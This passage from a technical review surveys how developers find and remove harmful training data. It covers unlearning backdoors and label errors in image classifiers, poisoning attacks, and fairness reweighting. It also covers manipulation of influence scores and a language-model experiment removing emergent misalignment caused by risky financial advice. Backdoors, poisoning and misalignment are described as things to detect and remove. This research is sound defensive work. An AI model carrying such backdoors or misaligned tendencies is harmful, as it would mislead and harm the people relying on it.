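Goel and colleagues suspected that the network stores a backdoor in a few parameters but spreads the confusion of two classes over many. The importance ratios support this, since a few parameters had ratios as high as about 800 in the network with the backdoor, while no ratio reached 200 in the one with swapped labels. SSD can therefore remove the effect of all the harmful examples when given only a few of them, provided that the effect depends on the same few parameters for all of them. A developer will not usually know in advance whether it does.

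The result also depended on careful tuning. For each discovery rate, Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest average of validation accuracy and the share of forget-set images whose predicted class had changed. This rule makes sense when every image in the forget set is corrupt, but if attribution has put clean images there, it favors settings that make the model misclassify them.

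How well an unlearning method works also depends on the task. SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its old answers on the forget set, struggled with the backdoor on CIFAR-10 but worked well on a medical dataset with two classes, tumour and no tumour, even when few of the harmful training examples had been identified. When there are only two classes, pushing the model away from the wrong answer also pushes it towards the right one.

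### Discovery rate and regularity

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* that the discovery rate alone cannot explain which methods fail. They add a second factor, statistical regularity, which is how much the corrupted examples resemble one another. Random labelling errors have low regularity because they share no pattern. Labels swapped between two classes are more regular, and backdoors are highly regular because every corrupted example has the same patch and label. One way to measure regularity is to train a model on some of the corrupted examples and test how well it predicts the corrupted labels of the others.

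The effect of a missed corrupted example spreads further when the corruption is regular. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 corrupted images and the developer finds 900. If the errors are random, the network can memorise the wrong labels of the remaining 100, but it learns nothing about the 900 removed images from doing so. If all 1,000 have the same patch, the network learns a rule from the remaining 100 that applies to every image with the patch, including the 900 removed. Retraining, or fine-tuning on the retain set, therefore brings back regular corruption much more easily than irregular corruption.

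Potion and example-tied dropout struggle with opposite kinds of corruption. Potion, a successor to SSD, looks for a small group of parameters that hold the corruption, so it does badly on random errors, which have no common location. Example-tied dropout gives each example a few neurons of its own during training, where the network can store that example's peculiarities, and switches all of these neurons off afterwards. This removes memorised errors without a forget set, but it doesn't remove a backdoor, which is stored in the neurons that all examples share.

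REM, the method that Schoepf and colleagues propose, accepts that training on the retain set will bring the corruption back and tries to control where it goes:

1. It adds new, randomly initialised neurons to the trained network.
2. It unlearns the forget set from the original network without using the retain set. For this it uses negative preference optimisation (NPO), a more stable relative of gradient ascent.
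3. It fine-tunes the enlarged network on all the training data to restore accuracy. Every example passes through the original network and some of the new neurons. All forget-set examples share the same new neurons, so that these become a channel for the corruption, while NPO continues to keep it out of the original network.
4. It discards the new neurons.

The experiments used 1,000 corrupted training examples, ten discovery rates from 10% to 100% and three levels of regularity. The table averages results over all these settings. The first column is accuracy on the corrupted images, measured against their correct labels, and the second is accuracy on clean test images. The combined score is the average product of the two.

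| Method | Corrupted images, CIFAR-10 | Clean images, CIFAR-10 | Combined score, CIFAR-10 | Combined score, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| NPO alone | 64.8 | 87.6 | 56.4 | 65.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 | 55.5 | 67.1 |
| Example-tied dropout alone | 57.0 | 88.0 | 50.1 | 51.4 |
| Retraining | 53.6 | 90.5 | 48.5 | 56.4 |
| SCRUB | 47.1 | 90.7 | 42.7 | 55.3 |
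| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 | 36.2 | – |
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 | 31.7 | 51.0 |

REM had the best average on both datasets, although the second used a different type of network, a vision transformer. Retraining did worse on average than plain gradient ascent, which earlier comparisons had often left out as too weak. Results varied a lot across the space. Gradient ascent failed in whole regions of it, and only REM worked reasonably well in every region.

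It is less clear how much of REM's success comes from the redirection itself. When Schoepf and colleagues replaced it with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set but kept NPO running, the combined score fell only from 73.4 to 69.8. NPO alone scored 56.4, so most of REM's gain over NPO seems to come from restoring accuracy while continuing to suppress the forget set. The redirection may matter more for regular corruption at low discovery rates, where fine-tuning is most dangerous.

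### Unlearning without a complete forget set

Some methods do without the original culprits altogether. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, save the gradient of the total loss at the end of training. Because the total loss is a sum over examples, subtracting the retain set's gradient leaves that of the forget set:

$$\nabla L(\mathcal{D}_{\text{forget}})=\nabla L(\mathcal{D})-\nabla L(\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

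Their method, RELOAD, takes one step of gradient ascent with this difference, resets the parameters that seem most specific to the forget set, and fine-tunes on the retain set. A company can therefore delete personal data immediately and have the model unlearn it later. But the company must still know which examples belong in the retain set, so the subtraction removes the need to store the forget set without solving the attribution problem. Any examples that caused the unwanted behavior but were never identified contribute equally to both gradients, so the subtraction cancels them out.

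RELOAD nevertheless corrected a backdoor from 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images at every discovery rate from 10% upwards. This is surprising, because its last stage trains on a retain set that can still contain 90 of those images. Perhaps so few examples cannot restore the backdoor in a network that has already learned everything else. Newatia and colleagues also report that BadT, which makes the model's outputs on the forget set random, did better than RELOAD on poisoned CIFAR-100 images. Goel and colleagues had found BadT poor at removing backdoors, so the ranking of these methods evidently depends on details such as the number of poisoned images and the tuning.

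If the developer knows the type of corruption, even the identity of the culprits may be unnecessary. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, make a small set of new images with the same kind of fault, for instance by adding the suspected patch. They fine-tune the faulty model on these images, which makes the fault worse, and then move the parameters in the opposite direction:

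$$\theta_{\text{corrected}}=\theta-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{worse}}-\theta)$$

For backdoors, $\alpha$ is the smallest value at which the patch works on at most 1% of the new images. The method almost eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy. It also undid much of the damage from random label errors. This is harder to explain, because the new images share no pattern with the errors the model memorised. Mozafari and colleagues argue that learning wrong labels of any kind moves the parameters in roughly the same direction.

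In language models, the forget set may also fail to match what the model has learned. *Confess What You Know* (2026) finds that this mismatch causes two failures, under-unlearning and out-of-knowledge unlearning. It proposes building the forget set from the model's own knowledge of a person or other entity, using questions about separate facts instead of the original data. The result came close to the best available forget set on several measures. In another setting, *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) removes a person from a model using a smaller support set, without going back to all of that person's data.

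Unlearning can still work when the forget set contains imperfect copies of the right documents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open language model, using damaged versions of the forget set. Hiding up to about 30% of the words or having a language model rewrite the documents made little difference, but unlearning became noticeably weaker when they hid more than that. Including a responsible document's content in the forget set seems to matter more than reproducing its exact wording.

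### Innocent examples in the forget set

All of these experiments on missing culprits assume that everything in the forget set belongs there. Goel and colleagues left the opposite error, including examples that don't belong, to future work. This error is serious in practice because a developer can always find more culprits by flagging more examples, at the risk of flagging some wrongly.

*Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses real attribution methods to choose the forget set for poisoned image classifiers. When the backdoor was a faint pattern spread over the whole image, EK-FAC found all 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, but only 2.9% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so it must have flagged about 17,000, a third of the training set. The paper's own method blurs, rotates or recolours a misclassified test image and gives it a random label, then flags the training images whose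 influence drops under most of these changes. This method also found all 500 poisoned images, but flagged fewer than 4,000 in total.

An experiment on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, shows how much harm comes from wrongly flagging clean images. A tenth of the training images contained a backdoor patch, and both methods found at least 99% of the patched images.

| Method | Flagged images that were poisoned | Share of training set flagged | Success rate of the backdoor afterwards | Test accuracy afterwards |
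|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 22.1% | about 45% | 0.3% | 68.7% |
| Delta-Influence | 49.0% | about 20% | 0.8% | 79.7% |

Both lists removed the backdoor, but the longer one lowered accuracy by 11 more points. Starting from ten misclassified test images instead of one reduced the drop in accuracy, and test accuracy with EK-FAC rose to 75.8%.

The harm from innocent examples also depends on the unlearning method. When Delta-Influence chose the forget sets on CIFAR images, retraining and fine-tuning on the retain set kept accuracy high, while SSD and SCRUB removed the poison but lost a lot of accuracy. Retraining only leaves out the innocent images, and other images can often teach the same things. SSD and SCRUB act on the forget set directly, so they also damage what the model learned from the innocent images. SSD therefore works well when the forget set misses some culprits, at least for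 backdoors, but badly when it includes innocent examples. Retraining has the opposite weakness. A developer choosing an unlearning method needs some idea of which error is more likely in the attribution. REM may not remove the need for this choice, because it was tested only on forget sets without innocent examples.

Innocent examples can also end up in a forget set because the developer doesn't know where the data came from, a problem that *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) studies. The OriginBlame software records who wrote each training example and keeps that information through later processing. Without such records, a developer asked to remove one contributor's work may have to discard the whole dataset. For four contributors to a set of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, that would mean deleting between 1.3 and 101 times as much as necessary, with the largest figure for a contributor with only 99 pages.

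Xue then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on questions and answers generated from Wikipedia pages and used NPO to unlearn three contributors. For comparison, he unlearned the same number of random records. In the table, perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a text, so it should rise on the forget set and stay low on the retained data. The last column shows the share of forget-set answers that the model could still reconstruct from partial prompts.

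| Contributor's share of the data | Forget set | Perplexity, forget set | Perplexity, retained data | Answers reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Before unlearning | 4.5 | 5.0 | 76% |
| 35.9% | Contributor's records | 8.3 | 7.0 | 50% |
| 35.9% | Random records | 8.1 | 7.5 | 5% |
| 11.3% | Contributor's records | 7.3 | 6.3 | 88% |
| 11.3% | Random records | 8.2 | 7.5 | 45% |
| 5.4% | Contributor's records | 7.3 | 6.5 | 79% |
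| 5.4% | Random records | 8.3 | 7.4 | 15% |

Unlearning the contributor's own records did less damage to the retained data than unlearning random records in all three cases. Xue suggests that random records resemble the rest of the data, so pushing the model away from them also pushes it away from what it should keep. But for the two smaller contributors, the model also forgot less of the targeted records, so weaker unlearning may partly explain the lower damage. Each result comes from one run, and the retained data differ from row to row. With representation misdirection (RMU), which scrambles the model's internal states on the forget set, unlearning the random sets did slightly less damage, though the model forgot little in any case.

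The experiment also tested forget sets containing every record from pages the contributor had worked on, including other people's work. For two of the three contributors, these sets led to even lower perplexity on the retained data than the precise sets did. Wrongly including examples closely related to the target may therefore be less harmful than including random ones, at least by this measure.

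### Easy and hard forget sets

Forget sets of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are to unlearn. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, found that specially chosen forget sets reveal behavior in unlearning algorithms that random ones do not. They recommend dividing a forget set into groups of similar examples and unlearning each group separately. This could help with sets chosen by attribution, which are likely to mix examples that caused the unwanted behavior with several kinds of examples that did not.

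Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, searched for the worst-case forget set, the one whose members a model still predicts best after unlearning them. Their algorithm alternates between unlearning a candidate set and adjusting the set toward that worst case. On CIFAR-10, a model retrained without a random 10% of the images misclassified 5.3% of the removed images. A model retrained without the worst-case 10% classified all of the removed images correctly.

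The worst-case images are ordinary images that the rest of the data makes redundant. Training on the other 90% of the data gave accuracy as good as training on subsets chosen by methods designed to pick the most useful data. In a set of celebrity photographs where most blond people were women, many of the worst-case examples were blond women. Such sets are hard only if the goal is to make the model fail on them. In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, untraining them is easy, because the retrained model behaves almost like the original. Fine-tuning only the last layers of the network matched retraining almost perfectly.

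Methods that replace the labels of the forget set with wrong ones did much worse. Fan and colleagues averaged the difference from retraining over four measures, including accuracy on forgotten, retained and new images. For these methods, the average difference was 2 to 7 percentage points on random forget sets and 25 to 37 on worst-case ones. One of the methods reduced test accuracy to 72%, compared with 95% after retraining. If attribution mistakenly flags typical, harmless images, this type of unlearning could do far more damage than tests on random forget sets suggest.

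### Random and systematic misses

Goel and colleagues drew their incomplete forget sets at random from the corrupted images. This is realistic for a developer who finds some of the corruption by inspecting a random sample of the data. The examples that attribution misses, however, are not random. It misses them for particular reasons, such as redundancy or a gradient that has shrunk because the model already fits the example.

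Suppose 400 images contain a white patch and 100 contain a red one, and each patch triggers its own backdoor. A random forget set with a discovery rate of 80% would contain about 80 of the red images, so an unlearning method such as SSD could learn from both kinds. An attribution method that finds every white patch and no red one has the same discovery rate, but its forget set contains no examples of the red patch's backdoor from which the unlearning method could generalise.

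Systematic selection can also make an incomplete forget set more effective. *Delta-Influence* tests its method on an attack called Witches' Brew, which changes training images almost invisibly, leaving their labels correct, so that the model misclassifies one particular test image. On CIFAR-10, the method flagged only about 97 of the 500 poisoned images (19.4%). Retraining without the flagged images stopped the attack completely, but retraining without the other 403 poisoned images left it fully effective. The paper concludes that only a few of the poisoned images cause the misclassification and that the method finds them.

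That conclusion is plausible but not certain, because the comparison was uneven. Only 3.3% of the flagged images were poisoned, so the successful deletion also removed about 2,800 clean images, while the other deletion removed none. Some of those clean images may have contributed to the test image's misclassification. Deleting only the 97 poisoned images would have settled the question.

In the same attack, the choice of query can make attribution miss culprits systematically. When Li and colleagues traced influence on a known poisoned training image instead of on the misclassified test image, they found 8.4% of the culprits, and the attack still succeeded every time after unlearning. On CIFAR-100, the same change of query raised the discovery rate from 62.4% to 84%, and unlearning either forget set stopped the attack. To separate the effect of how many culprits are missed from the effect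 of which ones are missed, researchers would have to compare forget sets that contain the same number of culprits and the same innocent examples, with the culprits drawn at random in some sets and chosen by attribution in others.

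## Cleaning, relabelling and reweighting experiments in classifiers

Instead of unlearning, a developer can change the training data and retrain the classifier. In most such experiments, nobody knows in advance which training examples cause the problem, so researchers judge the attribution scores by the results of retraining, such as fewer errors or smaller differences between groups of people.

### Deleting harmful images

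Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, deleted the training images that most raised a classifier's loss on held-out images. They found these images by retracing the training run, which used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a method that updates the parameters after each small random batch. Their approach was an early form of the method that MAGIC later made almost exact. Unlike TracIn's scores, their scores also include how later training steps enlarge or shrink an example's direct effect.

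Hara and colleagues first tested their scores on networks with two layers of eight units, trained on only 200 examples so that they could leave out each one in turn to measure its true effect. On three datasets, Kendall's $\tau$ between the scores and the true effects was 0.45 to 0.75, compared with 0.27 to 0.54 for damped influence functions. The scores identified roughly 8 to 15 of the 20 most influential examples, and influence functions identified 4 to 10.

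They then trained convolutional networks on 50,000 MNIST digits and 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, repeating the experiment with 30 random splits of the data. Deleting 100 images flagged by the new method lowered the error rate in 25 of the 30 repetitions on MNIST and 26 on CIFAR-10. Deleting random images, or images flagged by either of two outlier detectors, brought no significant improvement. One detector picked images with noisy or vivid backgrounds, which look odd but evidently did the classifier little harm. Deleting images flagged by influence functions helped, but less than the new method did.

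In the main test, Hara and colleagues trained the networks on all the images for 19 epochs and removed the flagged ones only for the twentieth. This is closer to brief fine-tuning than to full deletion, so it suits gradient-based scores. They did not try deleting the images with the highest training loss, which would have taken almost no computation.

### Changing labels instead of deleting

Deletion throws away whatever else an example could teach. Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, kept the harmful examples and changed their labels. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives probability $p$ to an example's current label. Reversing the label changes the loss from $-\log p$ to $-\log(1-p)$, and the gradient changes by

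$$\nabla L_{\text{new}}-\nabla L_{\text{old}}=-\frac{1}{1-p}\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}$$

Deleting the example changes the gradient by only $-\nabla L_{\text{old}}$. Relabelling should therefore have $1/(1-p)$ times the effect of deletion, or twice at $p=0.5$ and 100 times at $p=0.99$. With more than two classes, the method uses the same new loss, which trains the model against the current label without specifying the correct one.

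Kong and colleagues use this to prove that relabelling harmful examples lowers the test loss more than deleting them. The proof assumes that the influence estimates are correct and that the effects are additive. If the scores wrongly flag a helpful example, relabelling it does $1/(1-p)$ times as much harm as deleting it. Selection errors therefore do the most damage on examples the model had fitted confidently.

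The experiments show both the benefit and the risk of these corrections. With logistic regression, relabelling gave the lowest or joint-lowest test loss on nine of ten datasets. The table gives the test loss for two neural networks trained on data without planted errors. LeNet is the smaller network.

| Data and network | No correction | Random relabelling | Deleting harmful examples | Relabelling harmful examples |
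|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.0283 | 0.0407 | 0.0256 | 0.0251 |
| MNIST, larger network | 0.0322 | 0.0385 | 0.0289 | 0.0281 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 1.164 | 1.625 | 1.172 | 1.263 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 0.774 | 0.830 | 0.786 | 0.605 |

On CIFAR-10, LeNet classified images poorly to begin with, and Kong and colleagues suggest that this made its influence scores unreliable. Deleting training examples based on those scores raised the loss by less than 1%, while relabelling raised it by 8.5%.

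The number of relabelled examples matters for the same reason. Kong and colleagues relabelled only examples whose estimated harm exceeded a threshold, and varied that threshold in experiments with a logistic regression that separates the digits 1 and 7.

| Threshold | Relabelled, clean data | Test loss, clean data | Relabelled, 80% of labels reversed | Test loss, 80% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
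| No relabelling | 0 | 0.0245 | 0 | 1.5975 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 0.0235 | 6,140 | 0.1009 |
| 0.002 | 71 | 0.0207 | 6,545 | 0.0465 |
| 0.0002 | 530 | 0.0903 | 6,589 | 0.0405 |

On clean data, relabelling 71 images helped a little, but relabelling 530 almost quadrupled the loss. When most labels were reversed, the lowest threshold worked best. A developer who does not know how many labels are wrong needs trusted data to choose the threshold.

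The influence scores need trusted data too, because they measure harm on a clean validation set. When 40% of the labels were reversed, relabelling reduced the test loss from 0.52 to 0.34 with 100 validation images and to 0.08 with 1,000.

### Why mislabelled examples are an easy case

Researchers often test attribution by planting wrong labels and checking whether the scores identify them. But mislabelled examples stand out even if the scores are bad at predicting the results of retraining. The factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the label, scales an image's gradient just as it scales a token's. It is 0.01 for a correctly labelled image with $p=0.99$ and 0.99 for a mislabelled one with $p=0.01$, so any score that multiplies by the example's gradient starts out 99 times as large for the mislabelled image. Only a very large error in the curvature would hide that difference.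 In Li and colleagues' noisy-label experiment, only the score that ignored labels was barely better than chance.

The training loss alone may be enough to find such examples. Kong and colleagues also built a version of their method that relabels the examples with the highest loss, partly because they expected influence estimates in deep networks to flag clean examples and miss harmful ones. When they gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels, this version raised test accuracy from 55.6% to 77.3%. Identifying the examples took 0.6 seconds, compared with seven to nine hours for influence functions. Kong and colleagues compared the two versions only on running time, so their results do not show whether using influence functions would have improved accuracy further.

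Label errors are harder to detect once the network has memorised them, because their loss and gradient are then small. Training loss is also misleading when 80% of the labels in a two-class task are reversed, because the model learns the reversed labels and the correctly labelled images have the high losses. Influence on a clean validation set can still identify the reversed labels as harmful.

A high loss can also mean that an example is correctly labelled but unusual. If most old people in a set of photographs are men, a classifier may misclassify the old women, and deleting high-loss images would remove the examples it needs. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) found that a score for detecting mislabelled examples needs extra conditions to work on biased data.

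### Reweighting for fairness

Correcting unequal treatment therefore requires scores that measure the effect on each group. Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, gave every training example its own weight, where most earlier methods had given one weight to a whole group. One of their fairness measures is equal opportunity, the difference in average loss between two groups among people whose correct label is the favourable one, such as borrowers who do repay:

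$$\mathbb{E}[L\mid a=1,\,y=1]-\mathbb{E}[L\mid a=0,\,y=1]$$

Here $a$ is the group and $y$ is the correct label. Li and Liu estimate each example's influence on this difference and on the overall loss. They then look for the smallest total change in the examples' weights that should eliminate the difference without raising the overall loss.

Li and Liu prove that, under certain conditions, some choice of weights on the training examples improves fairness without increasing the overall loss. The model must not already be at a local optimum for fairness, the gradients of fairness and overall loss must not be parallel, and the gradients of the training examples must span parameter space. Some small change to the parameters then achieves the improvement, and some choice of weights produces that change. On several tabular datasets about people, Li and Liu report that their method achieved equal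 opportunity without reducing performance, whereas earlier methods reduced it noticeably.

As with FairIF, the size of the scores matters. If every influence estimate were three times too large, Li and Liu's method would make only a third of the necessary change in weights, and about two thirds of the gap would remain. The theorem is also about small changes, so it is less reliable when the gap is large.

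A more recent method, *IFFair* (2025), computes weights that reduce the difference in influence between groups. In tests with two networks and seven datasets, it balanced fairness and performance better than earlier methods that adjust the data before training. The tests used four measures of fairness and three of performance.

A method can look harmless when the chosen measure does not single out the people it harms. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) studied reweighting as a general fairness method, using simulated data that varied in the size of each group and how common the predicted event was. Under some conditions, reweighting stopped a model from underestimating the risk for one group but made it underestimate the risk for another. This happened with six types of classifier, from logistic regression to neural networks, while overall accuracy hardly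 changed. Perfect influence scores would not prevent this if the developer computed them for the wrong measure, which would be a specification mismatch.

### Deleting examples that hurt the worst-served group

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, tried to raise worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group a classifier serves worst. They used TRAK to estimate how each training example affects each validation example, and averaged these scores within each group to get $\tau_i(g)$, the effect of example $i$ on group $g$. They then combined the groups into one score:

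$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau_i(g)}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

where $\ell_g$ is the original model's loss on group $g$, so groups with a higher loss count for more. They deleted every example with a negative $A_i$ and retrained. This requires group labels for the validation set but not for the training set. A second version needs no group labels and guesses the groups from patterns in the TRAK scores.

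The tests covered age and hair colour in photographs of celebrities, birds that usually appear against a typical background, and pairs of sentences (MultiNLI). One comparison method gives extra weight to examples that a first model misclassified. Another deletes examples at random until all groups are the same size, which requires group labels on the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

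| Task | Ordinary training | Extra weight on errors | Equal groups | D3M | D3M without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 56.7 | 61.0 | 68.5 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| Hair colour | 45.9 | 81.6 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| Birds | 57.9 | 63.6 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 81.0 |
| Sentence pairs | 67.2 | 72.6 | 67.8 | 76.0 | 75.0 |

D3M beat selection by error on every task, by 3 to 24 percentage points. On the age task, it deleted about 10,000 of 50,000 images, whereas balancing the groups required deleting 30,000.

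D3M succeeded even though TRAK often predicts individual outputs poorly. D3M is more tolerant of errors because Jain and colleagues averaged TRAK over 100 models and then over all the validation examples in a group, which cancels much of the random error. They also deleted many examples at once, so no single score mattered much.

Many of the flagged images belonged to recognisable types, such as people labelled "young" with grey hair. Deleting all images of the five most harmful types raised worst-group accuracy on the age task only to 68.4%, so the individual scores captured information that these types missed. Jain and colleagues also found many labelling errors among the flagged images, such as platinum blond hair recorded as grey. That error would not affect a classifier trained only on age.

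In the age task, average accuracy over the four groups rose from 78.0% to 81.1%, a much smaller gain than the worst group's. The other three groups must therefore have lost at least two points on average. The same calculation for hair colour gives a loss of at least three points.

Jain and colleagues used D3M to correct errors on ImageNet one class at a time. In one case, the model tended to miss uncooked cauliflower. After the correction, worst-group accuracy in that class rose from 63.6% to 79.6%, and overall accuracy fell from 63.97% to 63.70%. Only 50 of the 50,000 test images show cauliflower, so the model got three or four more cauliflower images right but made about 135 more errors overall. Chance differences between training runs could explain much of that increase, although overall accuracy was also slightly lower after D3M corrected each of three other classes.

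### Scores distorted on purpose

All these corrections assume that nobody has tampered with the scores. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that slightly altering a test image can change which training images appear responsible for its classification. They trained only the last layer of a network, on 1,000 images, to tell roses from sunflowers. They then made changes too small to see to 200 test images. The network still gave these images the same labels, but on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. The influence scores before and after the changes were essentially uncorrelated. Even random changes of similar size lowered the rank correlation to about 0.8.

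Ghorbani and colleagues did not test a correction, so how much this would harm one is unknown. They also point out that the scores may be right for both versions of the image, because the network responds differently to each. The risk is greatest for a developer who traces an error from a single image. Averaging over many images, as D3M does, should make the ranking harder to distort unless someone has altered most of them.

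Manipulating the model instead of the test images can make a correction based on influence scores less fair. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) considered a dishonest party that trains the model from which others compute influence scores. They tested Li and Liu's reweighting on three standard fairness datasets, using logistic regression. The altered model was as accurate as the unaltered one, but its scores led to different weights. The classifier trained with those weights had a demographic parity gap up to 16% larger than without manipulation. This gap is the difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions. The classifier's accuracy was about the same, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the loss of fairness.

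In a separate test on image classifiers, Yadav and colleagues tried to make a chosen training image the most influential one. They succeeded for 64% to 88% of the images, depending on the dataset, and the classifier's accuracy fell by at most three percentage points. They also proved that in some datasets certain examples cannot rank first under any model.

Yadav and colleagues say the vulnerability arises because models with similar predictions can have different influential examples. Honest developers face the same problem, since two equally accurate models may lead them to different corrections. One defence the paper suggests is to check whether the model is at a minimum of its training loss, as influence functions assume. That check is reasonable for logistic regression, but many honestly trained neural networks would fail it because their training stopped early.

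## Deletion, upweighting and rewriting experiments in language models

A language model fine-tuned as an assistant picks up many habits from a mixed collection of example answers, and nobody labels which examples cause which habit. Rosser, Lee and colleagues tried to remove such habits from OLMo-3 7B by deleting the documents with the highest attribution scores. For most of these habits, this worked no better than deleting documents at random, although they had expected it to succeed.

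### Deleting documents to remove seven habits

OLMo-3's developers trained it in stages. After pretraining on general text came mid-training, on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning, and then supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Rosser and colleagues imitated the fine-tuning on a smaller scale, using LoRA and 1% of the data, which gave them their 25,000 documents. They picked seven habits that the fine-tuned model showed more than the mid-trained one:

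- putting text in bold and using other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid
- refusing possibly harmful requests and redirecting the user.

For each habit, four methods (EK-FAC, activation similarity, a probe and a language-model judge) ranked the documents, and the mid-trained model was retrained without the top 10% or 25% of each ranking. At 10%, targeted deletion generally did no better than random deletion for any habit except refusal, and the habits stayed about as strong as in the model trained on all the documents. Deleting 25% did not work much better. The deletion meant to stop the model from validating users' feelings removed about fifty times as many documents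 as contain the telltale wording, yet the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before.

After the deletion based on the probe for ethical frameworks, the retrained model scored like the mid-trained model on every habit, not just the target one, so the fine-tuning had evidently failed to turn it into an assistant. A developer who measured only the target habit would have counted this deletion as a successful correction.

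In one test, Rosser and colleagues deleted more and more of the documents that the judge identified as causes of the model's habit of presenting both sides. The habit weakened, but it weakened just as much when they deleted random documents. If they had compared the results only with the original model, the judge's ranking would have looked useful.

These tests could detect only large effects, so some rankings may have been slightly better than random without the tests detecting it. Each habit had 100 test questions, so a simple count of the answers showing the habit gives a share with a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Two models could therefore differ by as much as 14 points by chance, even before allowing for variation between training runs.

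Deleting flagged documents did reduce refusal, most effectively when the judge or the probe selected them. Rosser and colleagues then tested whether adding flagged documents would increase it. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone did not make the model refuse more. When they added the top 25% of the documents flagged for refusal, the model refused more often than the one retrained without the top 10%. Because deleting the documents reduced refusal and adding them increased it, the two results together are much better evidence of a cause than either alone.

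### A test with a known bad source

To check that their methods worked at all, Rosser and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew which documents caused the bad behavior. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they deleted the 6,000 documents it ranked highest and retrained the model. They then asked every retrained model eight questions, 100 times each, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The oracle in the last row used the true source of each document to choose which ones to delete.

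| Method | Culprits deleted | Discovery rate | Ordinary documents deleted | Misaligned answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | – | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 50.3% | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 70.8% | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation similarity | 4,058 | 67.6% | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 76.4% | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 97.3% | 163 | 0.00% |
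| Oracle | 6,000 | 100% | 0 | 0.00% |

Random deletion left the proportion of bad advice unchanged, at about half, but misalignment still fell by a quarter, presumably because the model had only half as many examples to learn from. Most of the improvement after the EK-FAC deletion would therefore have happened with random deletion too. With about 800 answers per model, the difference of 1.8 points between EK-FAC and random deletion could easily be due to chance.

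Activation similarity found 191 fewer bad examples than EK-FAC, but correcting with it left half as many misaligned answers. The number of bad examples a method finds therefore doesn't determine how well a correction will work. Some bad examples may do more harm than others, and activation similarity may have found more of the worst ones. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) found that some bad examples in similar datasets produced more misaligned models than others. Variation between training runs may also explain part of the gap.

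This test was easy because the documents that caused the behaviour all came from one source and shared a distinct subject, bad financial advice, which a judge can recognise by reading it. The test shows that the methods can find a distinct set of responsible documents and that deleting such a set can remove the behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that the methods found the right documents among the 25,000, where a behaviour might come from conversations on any subject.

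### Why the other habits survived

The methods may have flagged the wrong documents, or nearly every document may contribute a little to a habit. Alternatively, the model may have had the habit before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may only have brought it out by making the model behave more consistently like an assistant. Rosser and colleagues favour this last explanation for most of the habits, though they say confirming it would take more work.

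The judge's instructions give some reason to suspect the rankings. For every habit, the instructions were to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical reasoning. Only the description of the habit changed. These signs are obviously related to presenting both sides of a question but hardly at all to bold text. Still, the judge did almost perfectly on the financial advice with the same instructions, and the other methods, which work quite differently, failed on the same habits.

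Training on a single subject provides better evidence against this explanation. Rosser and colleagues fine-tuned the mid-trained model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Both models leaned liberal and presented both sides. If coding problems alone are enough to produce a habit, deleting 10% of the full dataset could not remove it, even with a perfect ranking of the documents. Bold text, validation of feelings and refusal were less prominent in these models, so the argument is weaker for those habits.

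The single-subject results fit both of the other explanations, because each coding problem might teach a little of a habit, or the problems might all bring out an assistant that already has it. To separate the two, Rosser and colleagues looked for the habits in the mid-trained model. Only 14.5% of its responses were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 49% for their own fine-tuned model and 98% for the published one, so they counted only the usable answers. Separately, they made the model start its reasoning with "Okay,". Each change moved every habit towards its level in the fine-tuned model, except that the opening word did not increase refusal. The difference disappeared for some habits, but a noticeable gap remained for bold text, validation of feelings and refusal.

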